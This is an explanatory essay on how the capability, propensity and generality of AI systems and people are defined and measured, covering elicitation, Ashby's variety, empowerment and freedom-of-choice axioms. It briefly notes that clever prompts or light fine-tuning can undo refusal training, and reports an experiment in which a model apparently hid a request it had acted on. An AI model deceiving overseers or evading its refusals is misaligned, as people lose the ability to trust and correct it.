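# How the capability and generality of AI systems and people are defined and measured

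## What does it mean to say that a system can do something?

The capability of an AI system or a person is what that system or person is able to do. Generality is how widely that ability extends across different tasks. Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century, and AI developers, regulators and academic researchers now test AI systems to track their progress, judge whether new ones are safe to release and find out which jobs they could take over. These groups disagree about what such tests measure, partly over statistics and test design and partly over the simpler question of what "can" means.

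A test from early 2025 shows the difficulty. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave a list of 50 names to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a Google language model (a program that continues a text piece by piece), and asked it for the 25th. It gave the right name 21.33% of the time. When they pasted the whole prompt in twice, the figure rose to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. They suggest this is because such a model processes text from left to right, so each piece can draw only on what comes before it. With a single copy, the model processes all the names before it reaches the question, but a second copy lets it process the names again after the question.

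Nothing inside the model changed between the two tests. Which figure shows what it can do?

### Capability, performance and propensity

Performance is what a system did on a given occasion or test, so both figures are correct reports of performance. Capability is what a system can do when conditions are right and it is directed at the task, and the higher figure is the better guide to that.

The distinction between capability and performance comes from cognitive science, where capability is usually called competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone, quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025), defines competence more fully, as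 the set of internal rules and states that explain a capacity. On either definition, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. It is easy to confuse with capability, because a system that would not do something and one that could not may produce the same output. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models reply to people in crisis, tries to separate the two. For each criterion that a model's reply had missed, the researchers showed the model a reply that met it and asked which of the two was the better message to send. They then stated the criterion and asked again. Of the marks that models had lost, 85.0% were for criteria that the model could apply once they were stated, although it had not preferred the reply that met them before then. Only 4.1%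 were for criteria where the model still could not tell the two replies apart. Recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, so the 85% suggests unused ability but does not prove it.

A more direct check is to ask for the missing behaviour. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models produced a type of content in 80 to 87% of trials when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The researchers ran only 90 such trials, after the main study, and describe them as exploratory.

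Formal definitions of capability need a few more terms. A state is a complete description of the system's surroundings at a given moment. For a language model without tools, the state is just the text in front of it. An action is one thing the system can do next, such as writing one more token (a word or a piece of a word). The action space is the set of all actions, or sequences of actions, available to the system, and its policy is the learned or written rule it uses to choose among them. A task is a problem with a standard of success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a mapping from a set of inputs to a set of outputs or actions. One list of names with its question is an item, and a fixed set of items with a scoring rule is a benchmark. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options,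 and n bits correspond to 2ⁿ such options. Picking out one of 50 equally likely names therefore takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

### The conditional analysis

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the most careful account of what "can" means for a model. The paper develops this philosophical account by correcting simpler ones.

To have a capability, a system must succeed reliably. If one success were enough, a program that picks every token at random would have every capability that any language model has ever displayed, since it could produce any of their answers by luck. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use something like the following definition: a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of choosing among likely tokens) in which it reliably succeeds.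 This gives a sensible result for the 25th name, but it is too broad. A prompt could tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then ask for 23 + 34. The answer would be right, but nobody would call it addition. A tester who supplied the right number each time could get a perfect score from a model that cannot add.

Harding and Sharadin fix this by adding a condition. A model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at it across the test questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at that thing. They call being directed at something "trying", but they do not mean a wish or an effort of will, and they leave open whether models are agents.

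They offer a test of behaviour in place of a will. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding will give a new answer if 24 replaces 23, and the same answer if "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". The model instructed to output 57 fails the first half of this test. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to output 57, but it fails the second half because rewording the problem is likely to change its answer. An evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest, though the result deserves little trust if few outputs remain.

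Suppose a company puts a filter between a model and its users that blocks all harmful output. On the conditional analysis, the model can still produce harmful text because it keeps its general ability, but the deployed product cannot. This seems right, and the distinction matters to anyone who might later run the model without the filter.

It is harder to decide whether a system can do something when the obstacle is inside the model. Developers tune models on human preferences so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this leaves most capabilities intact and makes the model less likely to try, and they point out that a little further tuning or a cleverly worded prompt often undoes the effect. But if the tuning worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had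 lost the ability.

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s, and it is the main weakness of the approach. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues propose a repair that requires the agent to have some practically available action that would bring about the result if tried. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin suggest reading "available" as the probability the model gives to outputs that count as that action. Philosophers still dispute whether the repair works. Even if it does, it makes ability a matter of degree, so the evaluator has to decide how improbable an action must be before the model counts as unable to do it.

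Other researchers avoid the problem by using a less demanding definition. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition is much easier to apply, but it gives Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a separate capability for each prompt, so the question about the 25th name cannot arise. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a middle position and defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of items that make similar demands, so neither a single answer nor a benchmark's label shows whether a system has a capability.

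### Failure, success and elicitation

Under the conditional analysis, a system need only succeed under *some* set of background conditions, so failure is weaker evidence than success. An evaluator can establish a capability by finding one such set, but would have to try every prompt, tool and setting that might have helped before concluding that the capability is absent.

A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin cite an older language model, BERT, which did well on tests of logical inference largely by checking whether the conclusion used the same words as the premises. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard data set on cause and effect. Evaluators know how to write new test items that can expose both problems, but they have no comparable method for showing that a system failed because it lacked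 the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf list ways in which a capable model can fail. The test may demand an ability beyond the one it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English has to understand a question about grammar as well as know the grammar. When Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences, the results were often better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests that a model's competence lies in those probabilities, and its performance in what it writes when prompted. A model may also lack room to compute, like a student who fails a sum in her head but solves it with pen and paper. Or one process inside the model may interfere with another. For example, small networks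 that have already learned a general method for a type of addition can keep giving wrong answers until training removes the answers they had memorised.

A 2025 dispute concerned whether AI models' failures on a puzzle could be blamed on the format of the test. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, and n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, began to fail at about 8 disks, or 255 moves, when they had to list every move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the format was to blame. Several models succeeded with 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, when they were asked instead for a short program that prints the solution.

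The reply shows that the models could specify the solution, but not that they could carry it out step by step, and it describes its own tests as preliminary. A lack of space also does not explain why, in the original results, one model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The models had clearly shown that they could write the program, but this is probably best treated as a separate capability from listing the moves.

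Elicitation is the work of finding conditions in which a capability appears. Prompting takes the least effort. In Harding and Sharadin's view, including a few worked examples gets the model to try the intended task, while an instruction to reason step by step raises the chance that it succeeds when it tries. Tools such as a calculator or a program interpreter remove demands unrelated to the capability. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, changes the system the most and is the hardest to interpret, since strictly it produces a different model. If very little fine-tuning is enough to bring out a behaviour, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin propose measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation this takes.

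No elicitation method works everywhere. Prompt repetition, which worked so well on the list of names, improved results in 47 of the 70 comparisons that Leviathan and colleagues made without step-by-step reasoning, and significantly harmed none. But *PARTREP* (2026) found that it lowered the score of one small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, from 62.5% to 60.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A measured capability is therefore a lower limit on what the system can do, and it rises with the effort and skill of the people eliciting it.

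### Fixing what is under test

Testers can treat a calculator as part of the test conditions, where it helps elicit a capability, or as part of the system, which makes it a different system. They have to decide before the test, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, the trained parameters and architecture that turn a text into scores for the next token. They treat everything else as background, including the prompt, the filter, the tools and the procedure that picks a token from the scores. They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all the tests of a system may count as part of it, so if a model never runs without a particular set of tools, the system is, for practical purposes, the model plus those tools. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators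 to report the conditions that identify the system, such as its name, version and any fine-tuning. They also ask for the operational context, which covers the means of access, the settings, the tools, the hardware and the budget of tokens or queries.

Some disputes about what a system can do depend on what counts as part of the system. Language models did about as well as people on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABD as MNO is to what?", but did worse when other researchers shuffled the alphabet. Those researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that solving the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. Whether the models failed at analogy therefore depends in part on whether the program interpreter is considered part of the system.

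The same choice arises for people, but it is so familiar that it goes unnoticed. A person alone, a person with pen and paper, a person with a computer and a team with a budget can do very different things, and "what humans can do" may mean any of them. A model may be unable to create malicious software on its own, while an inexperienced programmer can do so with the model's help. Harding and Sharadin treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence. Comparisons between people and models go wrong when one side gets help that the other doesn't. In one study of complicated grammar, people outperformed models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When the models were given a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better.

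### Why tendencies need a different scale

Even if we specify the system and know its capability, we cannot predict its behaviour, because it may not do what it can. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by the law firm BCLP, lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that one type of score cannot measure both.

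For abilities they start from a standard formula in the statistics of testing. If θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of an item and a the sharpness with which the item separates strong from weak systems, then

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The chance of success never falls as ability rises. It is one half when ability equals difficulty and, with a = 1, about 0.88 when ability is two units above difficulty.

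More of a tendency often does. Suppose a system that favours red over blue has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight taste for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger taste is harmless. So each item has an ideal band, with a lower edge b₁ and an upper edge b₂, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two curves together:

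P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A is a scaling factor that brings the probability up to 1 in the middle of the band. The slopes are also made steeper when the band is narrow. If the upper edge goes to infinity, the last term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability, so ability is the special case in which the tendency can never be too strong.

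They tried this on 12 models and four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. The questions were deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer would point to a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Instructions pushed each model in one direction or the other, in graded steps. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured value closely followed the instructions, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. A propensity score therefore describes a model together with its instructions. Adding the tendencies to a profile of abilities slightly improved forecasts of which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks that the forecasting method had not seen, the gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On familiar benchmarks, there was no detectable gain.

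The results of a multiple-choice test of risk aversion are fairly easy to interpret. Claims about tendencies in open-ended behaviour are less certain, because the observer has to decide what the behaviour is an example of. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses an experiment in which a model wrote favourable comments about a company on request and later failed to mention the request. The experimenters interpreted this as spontaneous deception, but they had not ruled out that the model did not see the request as improper and so had nothing to hide.

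### Three families of definition

Definitions of capability differ most over what to measure. Many researchers look for underlying abilities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success over many tasks, including tasks that nobody has yet given it. On this view, the list of names matters only as a sign of a wider ability, such as keeping track of position in a long text. Such abilities are useful for prediction, but nobody observes them directly.

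Task-based definitions stay closer to what testers see. They define a system's capability by the tasks it completes, at a stated success rate and under stated conditions. The result for the names, for example, is 21.33% or 97.33%, depending on the prompt. Such a figure is easy to check, but what it shows about capability depends on who chose the tasks and whether those tasks represent anything broader.

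A count of outcomes is the number of distinguishable results a system can bring about, whether or not anyone values them, so it needs no list of worthwhile tasks. If a user could direct a model to any one of the 50 names without error, its count would be 50, or about 5.6 bits. The program that picks tokens at random is an awkward case for this family because it can produce every text that a language model can, but no one can direct it to any of them.

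## Can capability be measured by counting the outcomes a system can bring about?

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed a count of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in machines and living things. He called the number of distinguishable elements in a set its variety. The series c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters but a variety of three. Ashby also used the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A farmer who can tell 8 breeds of chick apart distinguishes 3 bits. His wife, who can tell the sexes apart but not the breeds, distinguishes 1 bit. Together they can sort chicks into 8 × 2 = 16 classes, or 3 + 1 = 4 bits.

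The number of outcomes counted depends on which ones the observer can tell apart. A signaller with two semaphore arms, each with eight positions, can make 8 × 8 = 64 signals. A distant observer who can't tell which arm is which sees only 36, because one arm up and the other down looks the same as the reverse. Ashby concluded that variety, his term for the number of distinct possibilities, may have no definite value until the observer's ability to distinguish them is specified.

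Variety is also a property of a set of possibilities, and a single event doesn't reveal it. In another of Ashby's examples, two prisoners of war each send home the message "I am well". The first could choose among three reports on his health, while the second's captors allowed only that message. Only the first prisoner's wife therefore learns anything about her husband's health. Similarly, one action by an AI system doesn't show what else the system could have done.

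### The law of requisite variety

Ashby used variety to work out how much control a regulator can have. A regulator, such as a thermostat or a cyclist in gusty wind, is anything that keeps a result within limits despite disturbances. He reduced the problem to a game played on a table of letters. The disturbance sets the row, the regulator selects a column based on that row, and the letter where they meet is the outcome.

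| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three responses, the regulator can get *a* every time by playing β against 1, α against 2 and γ against 3. It can also force *b* or *c* every time. Without γ, it can still get *a* against the first two disturbances, but the third leads to *b* or *c*, so at least two outcomes occur. With only α, the disturbance determines which of the three outcomes occurs.

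This happens because no letter appears twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome against only one disturbance. With 9 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes must occur, however well the regulator plays. In logarithms this becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses),

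where V is variety in bits. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. To hold a single outcome, which has a variety of 0 bits, a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces.

Having enough responses does not guarantee control. In another of Ashby's tables, the regulator has four responses, but the outcome *c* appears nowhere, so the regulator can never produce it. That table also breaks the condition about columns, because one response gives *a* against four of the five disturbances. Two responses are enough to get *a* against all five. The law does not apply when one response works against several disturbances, as a closed door keeps out both rain and stray dogs.

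The regulator must also perceive the disturbance. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen has all the usual responses but can't match them to the road. Ashby therefore treated a regulator as a channel that carries information from the disturbance to the response. His later paper *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* connects his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

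### Empowerment

Ashby's law concerns how a system keeps outcomes from varying, but to measure capability we want to know how much a system can make them vary. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a way to measure this in animals and robots without first choosing a goal. One of its starting points was the board game Othello, whose players had found that a position with more available moves is usually better. But counting moves is too crude, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have different results on different occasions.

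Their solution was to treat a system's actions as a message that it sends, and its later sensor readings as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that this channel can carry. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject with the same main title, give a version for a known starting state:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where

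I(A; S) = Σₐ Σₛ p(a) · p(s | a, r) · log₂ [ p(s | a, r) / p(s | r) ].

Here r is the state of the surroundings at the start. A is the system's choice of action, or of a sequence of n actions, and a is one possible sequence. S is the sensor reading after the last action, and s is one possible reading. The term p(s | a, r) is the probability of reading s after sequence a, starting from r. It depends on the system's body and surroundings, and the calculation takes it as given. The term p(a) is how often the system uses sequence a, and p(s | r) is the overall probability of reading s, which is the sum of p(a) · p(s | a, r) over all sequences. Σₐ and Σₛ are sums over every sequence and every reading.

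I(A; S) is the mutual information, which measures how much the reading reveals, on average, about which sequence came before it. "Max over p(a)" means we consider every way of dividing the system's choices among the sequences and keep the highest value of I(A; S). This maximum is called the channel capacity.

The probabilities have to come from interventions, not just from a record of what usually follows an action. People carry umbrellas before it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, whatever it would normally do.

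Mutual information is the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. If each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the second term is zero. The uncertainty about the reading is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment in this case is log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the system can reach, which is Ashby's variety applied to reachable outcomes.

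### Counting squares on a grid

The standard example is a grid where an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If the agent tries to move into a wall, it stays in the same square. Its only sensor detects which square it is in.

| Position and time | Possible sequences | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, one step | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| In a corner, one step | 5 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
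| In the open, two steps | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| In a corner, two steps | 25 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| In the open, five steps | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

In the corner, two of the five moves hit a wall and have the same result as staying. In the open, two steps give 5 × 5 = 25 sequences but only 13 outcomes, because north then east ends in the same square as east then north, and north then south returns the agent to where it started. The gap widens quickly, and with five steps there are about 51 sequences for every square the agent can reach.

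Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 10 by 10 squares, from early work by Klyubin and colleagues, in which an agent's empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. This means the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it starts.

Most actions in the real world sometimes fail. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one for left and one for right, and each does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time. If a user presses the two buttons equally often, the uncertainty about which way the machine will go is 1 bit. Knowing which button the user pressed still leaves

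0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Raising 2 to that power turns it back into a count, of about 1.4 effective outcomes. If the buttons failed 1% of the time, the count would be about 1.9, and if they failed half the time it would be 1, since the user would have no influence at all.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that a capacity describes what is possible over many repeated uses, so nobody can observe 1.4 outcomes in one press. Someone who could press the buttons thousands of times, and encode a message so that errors can be corrected, could send at most 0.53 bits per press. Someone who gets only one press still has a 10% chance of going the wrong way. The effective count is therefore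 a good summary of control over a long series of actions, but for a single dangerous action we need the failure rate itself.

### Why use capacity?

An easier method is to assume that the system uses all its action sequences equally often and calculate the information directly. For two steps in the open on the grid, this gives 3.54 bits, slightly below the capacity of 3.70. The result is lower because some squares can be reached by more sequences than others. Of the 25 sequences, 5 lead back to the starting square, while only one leads to the square two steps north.

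The difference can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent uses all the actions equally often, the outcome is almost always the same, and the information is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) But the agent can choose between two outcomes, so the capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which the agent reaches by using the unusual action half the time.

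This problem is common with long action sequences. Jung and colleagues describe a world with two actions and three states, one of which the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, the agent can always reach two distinguishable outcomes, and capacity correctly gives a count of 2 for every horizon from one step to five. If all sequences are used equally often, the count falls from 2 at one step to 1.75 at two steps and 1.14 at five, where nearly all of the 32 possible sequences end in the state the agent can't leave.

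Capacity fits the meaning of capability better because it measures what the system could do if directed at the task. For example, a person who knows one way to stand on a tightrope and a thousand ways to fall off can still bring about two outcomes, standing and falling.

### Finding the maximum

When results are uncertain, there is usually no simple formula for the best frequencies. Researchers find them with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from a guess and improves it in repeated rounds:

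1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall under these probabilities.
3. For each sequence, calculate a score d(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) · ln [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]. The score is high if the sequence leads to outcomes that are otherwise rare, and zero if its outcomes are no different from the overall mixture.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e to the power d(a), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
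5. Recalculate the scores and average them, weighted by the new probabilities. This average is the current estimate of empowerment in nats. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

The example with 100 actions is easy to work out by hand. Each action starts with a probability of 0.01, so the common state has a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. The 99 similar actions each score ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and the unusual one scores ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Step 4 therefore multiplies the probability of each similar action by 1/0.99 and that of the unusual one by 100. The values for the 99 similar actions now add up to 1, and the value for the unusual action is also 1. Dividing by their total gives the similar actions a combined probability of one half and the unusual action the other half. The average score is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and another round would change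 nothing. One round is always enough when there is no noise, but the algorithm may need many when there is.

The starting probabilities must all be above zero, because each round updates them by multiplication, so a zero would stay zero. The bigger difficulty is the amount of computation, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Five actions over ten steps already give 9,765,625 sequences. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and then extends the search from the places where they end. This makes longer horizons practical, but the count is approximate.

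### Time, observer and surroundings

Every figure so far depends on how much time the system has. In one step, an agent in the middle of a closed room of 3 by 3 squares can reach 5 squares, as many as an agent in an open field. In five steps, the first agent can reach 9 squares and the second 61. Allowing too many steps can also hide differences between positions. In a maze of 100 connected squares, an agent with 100 steps can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it starts, and the measure no longer ranks a dead end below a crossroads.

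More time can lower the effective number of outcomes. In the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, this number, measured from the first state, rises from 1.71 after one step to 2.17 after two, then falls to 2.02 after five. It falls because an action that should keep the agent where it is works only nine times in ten, so errors accumulate over more steps.

The observer's resolution matters as much as it did for the semaphore. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle that the agent can push. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If it also senses the box, empowerment rises near the box, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. The agent can now tell more of its effects apart, but its influence over the world hasn't changed. If the box can't move, empowerment falls near it because it blocks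 the way, whether or not the agent senses it.

An observer who records too much has the opposite problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count trajectories, meaning the full series of states that the system passes through. The agent with two steps in the open then has 25 outcomes instead of 13, because every sequence of actions produces a different route. If sensors register every past action, the number of outcomes always equals the number of sequences, whatever the surroundings.

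Positions in the physical world vary continuously, so with perfect measurement almost any two actions would have different results. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to their simulations, which has the same effect as limiting the observer's resolution. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also adds noise to keep the capacity finite, and uses a mathematical "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count. In both cases the researchers have to choose the amount of noise, and the number of outcomes depends on it.

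Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that an agent can perceive with its own senses. A neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect, it doesn't add to the patient's empowerment. This makes sense for a theory of how animals choose where to go, but it is less suitable for a safety test, because a machine can do damage it can't detect. A tester would want to count the effects that people can detect.

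Finally, a system's surroundings determine which outcomes are possible. Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment over three steps for a simulated taxi that can move around a 5 by 5 grid and pick up and drop off a passenger. For the same taxi, the values range from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. They are generally high in the centre and low in the corners. A waiting passenger raises the value at that spot and up to two steps away, because the taxi can then pick up the passenger within three steps.

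Empowerment is therefore a property of a system in a particular place. We can average it over many places, as Salge and colleagues do, but then we have to choose how to weight them. We also have to decide whether to assume the system knows where it is. Suppose that pressing a switch up turns the light on in half the rooms of a building and off in the other half. A person who knows which kind of room she is in has 1 bit of control over the light. If she doesn't know, her choice doesn't change the probability that the light will be on, and a calculation that ignores the difference between the rooms gives 0 bits.

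Resources limit the count in a similar way. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a "feasible" version of empowerment that includes only the action sequences the agent can carry out within its starting budget.

### What the body permits

Empowerment also leaves out skill, which is a more serious limitation for a measure of capability. Consider a safe with a million combinations, one of which opens it. As with the 100 actions, there are two outcomes, and the capacity is 1 bit. The owner, who knows the combination, has the same empowerment as a burglar who doesn't. The maximum in the formula assumes that the system can pick the best actions, so empowerment measures what the body and the surroundings permit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point about their own version, which uses the maximising behaviour only to score a state, not to predict what a person will do.

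This is a severe problem for language models. If a model's actions are the tokens it writes and the outcome is the resulting text, then every model with the same set of tokens has the same empowerment, and so does a program that picks tokens at random. They differ in their policies, so any useful count has to account for the policy. One way is to use how often the system actually chooses each action, as Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) do in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They call this effective empowerment.

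The channel can also start earlier, at the user's instruction. The model's policy is then part of the channel, and the capacity measures how well a user can steer the model. The program that ignores instructions and picks tokens at random now gets 0 bits, as it should. For the list of 50 names, a model that always followed the instruction would score 5.64 bits. Leviathan and colleagues tested only the 25th name, but suppose that their success rates held for every position and that wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 49 names. The single prompt, which succeeded 21.33% of the time, would then carry 0.48 bits, or about 1.4 effective names. The repeated prompt, at 97.33%, would carry 5.32 bits, or about 40 names. A less than fivefold rise in the success rate would thus give an almost thirtyfold rise in the number of names that the user can effectively select.

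Even this count does not measure success. A model that always gives the name after the one the user asked for, and the first name when asked for the last, is never right. Its capacity is still the full 5.64 bits, because each request leads to a different name. A user who noticed the pattern could get the 25th name by asking for the 24th. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for goals in general: outcomes can reveal exactly which goal a person was pursuing even if the person never achieves it. They also show that capacity can be very large over outcomes that are irrelevant to every goal.

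## Should every outcome count the same?

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Someone with ten jobs to choose from seems freer than someone with two, but it isn't obvious how much this depends on the number of jobs and how much on what the jobs are like. In the usual set-up, described in Ryan's lecture slides *Freedom* (2012), we start with a finite list of options and compare its subsets by how much freedom of opportunity each one provides. This takes the list as given, so it ignores negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others. The simplest way to compare the subsets is to count the options in each.

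### Three axioms that lead to counting

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that counting follows from three plausible axioms:

1. All sets with only one option give the same freedom, because they offer no choice.
2. Two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom. Economists call this independence.

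The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive, so if A gives at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A gives at least as much as C.

For example, by the first axiom, having only a train to get to work gives the same freedom as having only a car. Independence lets us add a bicycle to both, so {train, bicycle} gives the same freedom as {car, bicycle}. A bicycle alone also gives the same freedom as a bus alone, and adding a car to both shows that {car, bicycle} gives the same freedom as {car, bus}. Therefore {train, bicycle} and {car, bus} offer the same freedom, although they have no option in common. We can turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time in this way, so all sets of the same size give the same freedom.

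Under the second axiom, {train, car} gives more freedom than {train}. Adding a bicycle to both sets keeps the order the same, so {train, car, bicycle} gives more freedom than {train, bicycle}. An extra option therefore always adds freedom. Since all pairs give equal freedom, any three options give more than any two, and the same argument works for larger sets.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves described the resulting principle as "naive". The theorem is useful because anyone who thinks counting is wrong has to reject at least one of its axioms.

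### Bad options and near-duplicates

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom because it implies that someone forced to stay in a prison cell is as free as someone forced to go to a party they would have chosen anyway. Combined with the other axioms, it also implies that three terrible jobs give as much freedom as three excellent ones. Sen argued that freedom depends on the options that people have reason to value, so an option that nobody has reason to value adds little. This also casts doubt on the second axiom, since a restaurant does not give its customers more freedom by adding an inedible dish to the menu.

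Defenders of counting can reply that choice has more than one kind of value. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, draws on a distinction, discussed by Sen and others, between the instrumental value options have because they lead to good results and the intrinsic value of choosing itself. She treats Pattanaik and Xu's axioms as an account of one aspect of that intrinsic value. On that reading, the quality of the jobs affects a person's welfare but not how much choice she has.

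Sen's objection needs some adjustment to apply to capability rather than freedom. An outcome matters for capability if people have reason to care about it, for good or ill. A safety tester wants to know whether a system can write a computer virus, even if nobody has good reason to want the virus. But the tester would not care about most of the billions of meaningless strings that the system can also write.

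Near-duplicate options are a problem for independence. Suppose one town has only a train and another has only a blue bus. By the first axiom, the two towns offer the same freedom. Now both towns get a red bus. Independence implies that {train, red bus} and {blue bus, red bus} still offer equal freedom, but most people would say the red bus adds a real alternative in the first town and very little in the second. Critics who find this convincing reject independence, because the value of a new option depends on which options are already there.

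One response is to count only "essential" options, those whose removal would reduce a person's freedom. If every option is essential, this gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's. Otherwise, the ranking is transitive only under very restrictive conditions, so it often fails to put sets of options in a consistent order.

### Measuring how far options differ

Another response is to measure how different the options are from each other. Martin Weitzman did this in *On Diversity* (1992), with the conservation of species in mind. We need a distance between every two options, and a starting value for a set with a single option. The diversity V of a larger set S is then

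V(S) = max over x in S of [ V(S without x) + d(x, S without x) ],

where d is the distance from x to the nearest of the remaining options. In other words, each option adds only as much as it differs from its closest neighbour. We calculate this for every choice of x and keep the largest result.

Suppose a single option has a diversity of 1, the two buses are 0.1 apart, and the train is 1 away from each bus. The two buses together then have a diversity of 1.1, the train and one bus have 2, and all three have 2.1. If every option were 1 away from every other, V would equal the number of options, so counting is the special case in which all options are equally different.

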